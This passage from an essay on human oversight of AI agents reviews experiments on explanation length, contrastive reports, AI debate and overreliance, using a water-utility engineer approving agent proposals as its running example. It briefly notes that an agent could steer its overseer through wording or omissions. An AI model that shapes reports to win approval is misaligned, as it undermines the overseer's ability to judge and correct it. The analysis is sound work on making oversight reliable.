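People who saw the contrast with the predicted mistake learned more than those who saw one-sided explanations. The gap was 8 percentage points, which is less than half a question out of five but statistically reliable. The gap between contrast with the predicted mistake and contrast with a random foil was not quite statistically reliable, so predicting the mistake may not be what helped. While people had the AI system's help, accuracy was about the same with one-sided explanations (58%) as with contrast against the predicted mistake (56%), compared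 with 31% for people who had no help. The percentages allow for how well people did on the first five questions.

Contrast didn't make people follow more wrong suggestions, which is some evidence against the worry about short reports, but it didn't protect them either. When the AI system was wrong, people who had its help answered correctly 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions.

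That may be partly due to the foils. On those questions the system suggested the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the foil was the second most likely, so the explanation compared two wrong answers and left out the right one. An engineer would face the same problem if the agent explained why it wanted to shut one main rather than two, when she should flush the pipes instead. Buçinca and colleagues suggest testing foils that are better than the system's suggestion.

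Earlier experiments found that people follow fewer wrong suggestions if they commit to an answer before seeing a one-sided explanation. In this experiment, committing first made no difference. Buçinca and colleagues think that an explanation of why the AI system's choice was better than the participant's own may have been more persuasive than an ordinary one. If so, an accurate foil makes a report more useful when the agent is right but more dangerous when it is wrong.

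We can't tell from the study whether contrast makes people too sure, because participants rated how competent they felt at the task in general, not how confident they were in each answer. Their competence ratings did not differ reliably between explanations that contrasted the answer with the predicted mistake and one-sided explanations. The explanations also covered only three broad aspects (intensity, goals and preferences) and mentioned points in the foil's favour, so there was no long list of small considerations for them to leave out.

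### Trust in a pancake robot

Winikoff's own experiment comes closer to measuring confidence. Of 161 online respondents, 104 passed the attention and consistency checks. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations of what the machine did, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none.

People who read contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people who read full ones. On a 5-point scale, median trust was 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In two of the six scenarios, they were also surer that the machine had done what it should, though only one of those differences would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

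Shorter reports made people more confident, but the machines behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the extra confidence was justified. To show whether short reports make people too confident, the experiment would have needed scenarios in which the robot did something wrong.

The group without explanations had a median trust of 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, not reliably different from either other group. In two scenarios, this group was reliably surer that the machine had acted correctly than people who read the full explanation. So the full explanations may have lowered trust more than the contrastive ones raised it.

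The full explanations could have put people off for many reasons. One began "I have not collected the ingredients, I have not collected everything I need". Two of the drone's explanations mentioned a task of guiding a rescuer, although the drone was delivering supplies, and the contrastive versions left this out. Someone who trusts a machine less after reading such explanations may be reacting to the writing.

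### Reports that argue both sides

A short report doesn't show the margin because it leaves out the considerations on the other side, so another approach is to make the agent include them. Researchers sometimes call this contrastive too, but it differs from comparing an option with a foil. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people with a high-school education a language model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

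| Shown beside the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The last column, worked out here from their figures, doesn't support "only", since people who read the model's full reasoning told them apart equally well. Compared with reading the full reasoning, seeing arguments against an answer mainly made people readier to reject it. That may still be what an overseer needs if approving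 a bad action is much worse than delaying a good one.

But each group had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers. With so few, a gap of 11 points, like the one between seeing one side and seeing both, would arise by chance more than one time in ten. Seeing both sides also seemed to help least when people said they already knew the answer. In those cases, they were right 61.5% of the time, compared with 80% for people who saw the answer alone, though there were few such judgements.

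Two studies of debate did measure confidence. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Debate is usually compared with a single adviser, who argues for one answer whether or not it is right. A report that gives only the reasons for the agent's proposal is much like that adviser's argument.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 sessions with a debate and 448 with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after talking to the single adviser. When people started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended up wrong about half the time.

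Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser, so those who heard one side did worse than if they had always said 50%. The Brier score also reflects accuracy, and people were more accurate after debates, which accounts for some of the gap in scores. People were overconfident after both, mostly when they were more than 80% sure.

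Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found something similar with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates. With a single adviser it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, which may explain part of its rise. Highly confident judgements after a debate were more reliable than less confident ones.

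These debates lasted three rounds, and the sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes each. The results suggest that people judge better when they hear the other side, but they don't show what happens when an agent shortens a two-sided case to two lines.

### What the experiments leave untested

A direct test would compare a short contrastive report with a fuller one, include some bad proposals, and check people's confidence against how often they were right. None of these studies does all three:

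| Study | Shorter contrastive report against a fuller one | AI system sometimes wrong | Calibration among the main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winikoff | Yes | No | No |
| Palod and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Rahman and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly |

A limited search found no experiment that directly tests whether short contrastive reports make overseers overconfident. That claim is an inference from the arithmetic of the margin, experiments on how people treat missing information, and studies of one-sided advice.

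Studies that compare an explanation with no explanation can't answer this question, and their results conflict. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a model would answer follow-up questions. When they could read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, and tended to make them more confident. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, explanations had no detectable effect on confidence.

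Results for other designs are just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative ones and six with no explicit effect. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for checking AI output, says only that contrastive explanations may reduce overreliance without eliminating it.

### The case for the short report

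The best argument for a short contrastive report is that the overseer already knows something about the decision. As Miller argued, the question she asks shows what she is missing. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians said they would prefer a system that compares its suggestion with the existing standard of care. These clinicians know the standard treatment and the reasons for it, but not the reason to depart from it.

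Suppose the engineer already knows seven of the eight considerations in the table but hasn't realised that soil could get into the supply. Her own total is −3.5, so she would keep the main open. The agent needs to give her only one line, about the soil. That adds 4 points and brings her total to +0.5, which gives the right answer, and she knows it is a close call because she supplied the other seven considerations herself. A full report would make her read through those seven again.

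A contrastive report would also leave a busy overseer more time for the proposals that need it, and may help overseers who are too sure of their own judgment. Koch describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. An explanation that addresses the engineer's view gives her a specific reason to reconsider it.

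The effect of a short report therefore depends largely on whether the overseer already knows what the agent leaves out. With an ordinary pump fault, she has probably weighed the same considerations dozens of times, and one line may be all she needs. With a cracked main, which she sees every few years, she may not know about the old valve or the low pressure next door. If the agent doesn't mention them, nobody will take them into account. The agent usually has more data than she does, so she is least able to fill the gaps when she most needs its help.

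The defence also depends on the foil being the best alternative. If the agent argues against the mistake the overseer was about to make, and its own proposal is right, contrast works as its supporters claim. But if the agent argues against a weak alternative, she may become more confident in a bad proposal because it is better than something worse. The agent can't be certain which case it is in, because if it had known of a better option, it would have proposed it.

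Once an overseer is sure, it may also be harder to change her mind. In an exploratory analysis of the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found that when the AI system's answer conflicted with people's own, their odds of switching to it were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence (out of 5) they had before seeing it. That confidence came from their own thinking, not from a report, but if confidence from a report works the same way, an engineer who is sure after reading a two-line report will be slower to act on a later warning that the valve might jam.

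## How many considerations should a report carry?

If an agent's report includes too few considerations, the missing ones may be enough to reverse the engineer's decision. Adding more reduces that risk but makes her more likely to skip or misread the ones that matter. The best length is the one where the combined risk is smallest, and it depends on how close the decision is.

### The same eight considerations, clear and close

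The eight considerations in the closure example had sizes of 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 points. Suppose the agent lists the largest first, and each one it leaves out is equally likely to favour shutting the main or keeping it open. The engineer adds up the listed considerations and bases her decision on the total.

If the two largest considerations both favour shutting the main, she sees a lead of 7 points, and the other six reverse that lead in 1 of their 64 combinations of signs. If the two largest point in opposite directions, she sees a lead of 1 point, and the other six reverse it in 25 of the 64, or 39%.

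Suppose that every line she reads adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance that she misreads the report and decides wrongly. That figure is an assumption, though it is close to what one experiment seems to have measured. The table adds the two risks, which slightly overstates the total.

| Lines in the report | Clear decision: reversed by omissions | Clear decision: total risk | Close decision: reversed by omissions | Close decision: total risk |
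|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 39% | 42% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 7.6% | 17% | 23% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 10.6% | 11% | 20% |
| 8 | 0% | 12% | 0% | 12% |

The engineer does best with two lines when the decision is clear and with all eight when it is close. If each line added 5 points of misreading instead of 1.5, four lines would be best for the close decision (37%, against 40% for eight).

The second line is useful even though it can never change her decision, since 3 is smaller than 4. With one line, she knows only that the rest will reverse her decision about 20% of the time. She learns from the second line whether that chance is 2% or 39%, and so whether to read on.

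The omission figures are calculated from the scores. How fast misreading grows with length has to be measured in experiments, and researchers have done this mostly with artificial tasks.

### Explanations of two to ten lines

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and divided them among six experiments. Participants read about a computer that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. The computer explained its recommendation with a list of rules, for example, that a sad alien wants vegetables and either candy or spices. Participants had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

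In the two experiments on length, the list had 2, 6 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about 3.8 seconds to the time people took on meals and 3.3 seconds on medicines. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that changes to the explanations had little effect on accuracy, but their figures suggest a larger effect. They report changes of −0.012 per line for meals and −0.017 for medicines and describe these as logistic regression weights, which would make them negligible. But a logistic regression on only about a thousand answers per experiment could not have produced such precise estimates. The figures are more likely to be changes in the share of right answers, in which case accuracy fell by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points per line, or 9 to 14 points between two lines and ten.

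Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), much the same team, did not find this in a follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They recruited 900 people and added two tasks: predicting the recommendation, and saying whether a changed fact would make the recommendation right or wrong. Each extra line took only about one second, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. But the estimates are imprecise. In the meals version, the odds of a right answer could still have been about a third lower with ten lines than with two.

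Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, leaving between 52 and 88 people in each experiment. These participants may take longer over a harder explanation instead of getting it wrong, but an engineer with other requests waiting may not take the extra time.

The tasks were also easier than hers in that a participant could scan the list for the rule that applied and ignore the others, while someone weighing reasons needs all of them. And participants only had to judge whether the recommendation matched the explanation. An engineer could correctly confirm that a closure follows from the agent's reasoning and still cut off several thousand households unnecessarily.

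In Lage and colleagues' experiments, some explanations defined a new term, for example by saying that "windy" would stand for "checking the news or coughing", and then used it in later rules. Each new term slowed people by about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines did. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the conditions each time instead of naming them. So a label the agent invents, such as "class 2 pressure event", may shorten the report and still slow the engineer down.

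### Seeing how a model works and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing more of how a model works helps people catch its errors. In four experiments, 3,800 Americans estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple model. In the first two, everyone who had the model saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. The model used either two of the facts or all eight, and people saw either the weight it gave to each fact it used or only its prediction.

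A report can be unsafe even if it carries few considerations. One model overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for each bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of floor. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this bad price than people who couldn't. The number of facts the model used didn't strongly affect whether people corrected it, so even two visible weights did harm.

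The researchers think the weights drew people's attention away from the odd flat. People who saw two weights could also predict the model's price well, so they had just written down a high figure of their own, which may have pulled their final estimate up.

People who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, and their estimates for ordinary flats were the least accurate. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the first two experiments, but it appeared in both.

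The music study that Miller cites in favour of complete explanations seems to contradict this. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with one of four versions of a paper explanation. They scored each person's understanding of the system from 0 to 10, subtracting wrong statements from right ones. Three of the four best scores came from the group with the fullest and most accurate explanations. Most people who read the medium version scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected it to be the best compromise.

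With four or five people in a group, this result is suggestive at best. The two studies also measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues asked how well people understood the system in general, over a session that could last nearly two hours, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked whether people noticed that one prediction was wrong. The engineer needs general understanding too, but she could get it from training on the agent before it sends her any proposals. Each report can then concentrate on what is unusual about its proposal.

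Lage and colleagues mention a study by Adrian Bussone and colleagues that found both risks in a more realistic setting, with software that helps doctors make decisions. Very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the software too much. Short or absent explanations prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

### Newer studies

Researchers sometimes turn the results of such studies into targets for software. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) explains how a program classifies images by naming the concepts it used. It cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which people were most accurate with at most 8 concepts per explanation. The largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suggested a limit of 32. The newer paper checks that most of its own explanations use 8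 concepts or fewer, but doesn't test them on readers. The three numbers range from 8 to 32 depending on whether the question is what people can use, what they like or what they will tolerate, and none came from a decision like the engineer's.

A language model can also omit reasons while writing the report. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) has a model explain the output of programs that solve planning problems such as project scheduling. Given only a list of the conflicting constraints, the model covered every reason when there were fewer than five. Adding a graph of how the reasons connect made the explanations about 20 words longer on average, with similar readability. The paper identifies the small cases as ones that don't need the graph, so the risk of omitting a reason probably grows with the number of reasons. A program could catch such omissions before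 the engineer reads the report by comparing it with the agent's stored list of considerations.

Length may matter little when every version is short. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), people chose between a more and a less sustainable option, each with an explanation written by a language model. Differences in word count did not predict the choice. Explanations averaging 29 words and others averaging 34 both left choices at chance, while those that described a benefit or mentioned what other people do had an effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, but they compared larger differences in length and measured confidence rather than choice, so the two results are compatible. A two-line limit on explanations therefore wouldn't stop an agent from steering the engineer through its wording.

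### A line for everything left out

An agent could report the largest considerations and then add up the rest. In the closure example, the report would have three lines:

- Soil could get into the supply (4 points for shutting the main).
- The crack is losing water (3 points for).
- Six smaller considerations count 7 points against and 0.5 for.

The engineer can see that the total is 0.5, and she has read three lines instead of eight. The last line should give the points for and the points against, not just the net figure of 6.5 against. The same net figure could come from 20 points against and 13.5 for, and with that much on each side, a small scoring error could change the answer.

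The remainder line shows the margin that a short contrastive report leaves out. It doesn't help her notice that the agent has forgotten the care home or counted the school twice, because she can't see the items behind the number. She also needs some experience with the agent's scores to know what the points mean.

None of these studies tested such a line, and the evidence on whether people use a single summary figure is mixed. In Kulesza and colleagues' study, thirteen people received a figure for how confident the recommender was in each song. Only two mentioned it, once each, but none of them had to make a decision that depended on it. In the visual puzzles, where people had to decide, seeing the AI system's probabilities may have helped them correct more of its errors than reading its explanations did.

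The agent could also use the remainder to decide where to stop. It would list considerations from the largest down until the visible lead is bigger than all the omitted ones combined. If the three largest are +4, +3 and +2, the lead is 9 and the remaining sizes add up to 5.5, so three lines are enough. In the closure example, the lead doesn't exceed the remainder until the last line, so the agent would have to list all eight. The engineer could then infer from a long report that the decision was close.

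### Details on request

A layered report starts with a few lines and lets the reader open more detail. Kulesza and colleagues suggest this, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose hiding a model's weights until someone asks to see them. Neither team tested its idea.

There are some signs that people often won't open the next layer if the first seems sufficient. In the fact-checking study, people who read an explanation opened all of the source documents much less often than people who didn't. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that explanations made people less likely to ask the model a follow-up question.

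Asking for more does not always protect people either. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, watched 77 people work with a model whose answers contained planted errors. Some of those who accepted the errors had first hesitated and asked further questions.

Lower layers are therefore suitable for supporting evidence, such as the pressure log, but not for a consideration that could reverse the decision. If the old valve matters to the result, it belongs on the first screen, or at least in the remainder line. Even with layers, the agent still has to choose how many considerations go on top.

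### Combinations, missing faults and smaller questions

Some additions are worth a line because the engineer would work them out badly on her own. When Lombrozo told students how often the two diseases occurred together, far fewer chose the less likely explanation. The test involved one puzzle and 24 students, but the engineer can read an equivalent line in a few seconds.

The evidence for naming the faults that an explanation rules out is weaker. Online participants mostly ignored phrases like "not worn gears", and did better in one study that described each machine as being in a state with its own effects. Kulesza and colleagues saw a similar problem with information that a system lacks. All 17 of their participants had a complete list of the facts the recommender used, but each assumed at some point that it used others, such as the singer's tone of voice. One person had read the list several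 times and still asked whether the computer knew the lyrics. An agent with no reading from the bypass valve should therefore say so explicitly. If it lists only the gauges it read, the engineer may assume that it checked the valve too.

When facts interact, splitting the decision into smaller questions keeps each step below the limit of about four variables. In the experiments on rule lists, explanations with new intermediate concepts were a little like decisions in steps, since the reader had to settle whether it was "windy" before using the next rule. Participants took longer over these explanations. In Narayanan and colleagues' experiments, the share of right answers seems to have risen by 2 to 4 percentage points with each new concept, and they wonder whether harder material made people concentrate. Lage and colleagues found no such rise. Neither team tested splitting a decision into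 questions, so the case for it rests on the theory of Halford and colleagues and on the arithmetic of the pump example.

### Asking the engineer first

Another option is to show the engineer the facts and ask what she would do, and only then show her the proposal. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept an AI system's answer.

In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 new participants price twelve flats alone before seeing the model and revising their prices. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes about as well as people who didn't. Looking closely at each flat beforehand may have helped them notice the extra bathrooms. But the screen also showed them their own earlier price instead of their guess at the model's price, so they may simply have stayed near a more sensible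 number.

In the exercise study, however, committing to an answer first did not reduce the number of wrong suggestions people followed. Liu and colleagues, summarising earlier research, warn that cognitive forcing increases mental effort and can make people reject good advice. People may also defend an answer once they have committed to it, as results from the visual puzzles and Pacer and Lombrozo's memory experiment suggest.

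It would also waste effort on routine proposals. On ordinary flats, people who had the model would have been more accurate if they had accepted its price instead of adjusting it. An engineer who has to diagnose every pump fault from scratch will sometimes overrule the agent when it is right.

Most research on appropriate reliance may give too favourable a picture of ordinary approvals. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 took people through the decision in several steps and only 4 presented everything at once (2 did both). An overseer will usually see the proposal and its reasons together, so her situation is closer to the one in those 4 studies.

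A warning may achieve some of the same effect for less effort. In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message in red that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's bad price, and those who saw the weights no longer did significantly worse than those who didn't. But the researchers knew in advance which two flats were odd and showed the message only on those. An agent may not recognise an unusual case, and if it flags every third request, the engineer will probably stop noticing the warnings.

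### A hundred requests in a shift

Time limits how much any of this can help. Readers in the rule-list experiments took 1 to 3.8 seconds per line. At that speed, a ten-line report takes 8 to 30 seconds longer to read than a two-line report, which adds 13 to 50 minutes over 100 requests. One newly defined term in each report would add about 10 more minutes.

Suppose that 90 of the engineer's 100 requests are clear and 10 are close, with the same risks as in the first table. The agent could give every report the same length, or vary the length with the decision:

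| Policy | Lines to read | Reading time | Wrong decisions expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lines for every request | 200 | 3 to 13 minutes | about 8 |
| 4 lines for every request | 400 | 7 to 25 minutes | about 9 |
| 8 lines for every request | 800 | 13 to 50 minutes | 12 |
| 2 lines if clear, 8 if close | 260 | 4 to 16 minutes | about 5 |

Full reports do worst because the engineer misreads some of the 90 reports on clear decisions, where the extra lines add almost nothing. Varying the length prevents most of the mistakes on close decisions but adds 60 lines. The count weights all mistakes equally, but mistakes on clear decisions usually do more harm, which strengthens the case for keeping those reports short. It also assumes that the engineer reads the hundredth report as carefully as the first. If she doesn't, long reports will do worse than the table shows.

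This arrangement depends on the agent judging correctly which requests are clear. If it overlooks something, it can mistake a close decision for a clear one and send the engineer two lines when she needs eight. To guard against this, the utility could have the agent include the full list with a random one in twenty of the proposals it considers clear, and count how often the engineer then disagrees.

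None of these experiments measured how people approve a long run of requests from an AI agent. Liu and colleagues' study comes closest, because its participants worked under a time limit meant to make them need the model's help. They used GPT-4, now an old model, to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers logged every click, scroll and keystroke, then looked for patterns that went with accepting the planted errors.

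People who accepted few errors tended to read the task carefully first and edit what they copied from the model. People who accepted many tended to skip that reading and paste in whole sections. The study doesn't show whether skipping the reading caused the errors or whether people who already trusted the model saw no need to read. Clicking "approve" takes even less work than pasting and leaves fewer traces, so the time between opening a request and approving it would be one of the few signs that an engineer had stopped reading.

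### Report length by type of decision

| Decision | What the report should carry |
|---|---|
| Routine, and the engineer knows the usual considerations | The one or two that differ from usual, and the margin |
| Separate reasons with a clear lead | The largest, until the rest together could not reverse them, then a remainder line |
| Separate reasons, nearly balanced | All of them, with a running total and a statement that the decision is close |
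| Facts that interact | One short question at a time, with no more than two or three facts in each |
| Rival diagnoses | How often each full combination of faults occurs, including the parts that must be working |
| A rare consideration with severe consequences, such as a dialysis clinic on the main | That consideration, on the first screen, however long or short the rest is |
| Unusual readings, or an important reading missing | A warning before the proposal, and a request for the engineer's own view first if there is time |

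Several rows can apply at once. A report on a burst main in an old district might need a comparison of two diagnoses, a warning about a missing reading and a list of nearly balanced reasons, which could easily come to fifteen lines. An engineer who gets such a report once a month can probably spare the two or three minutes to read it, provided that the agent hasn't also been sending her fifteen lines about every pump.
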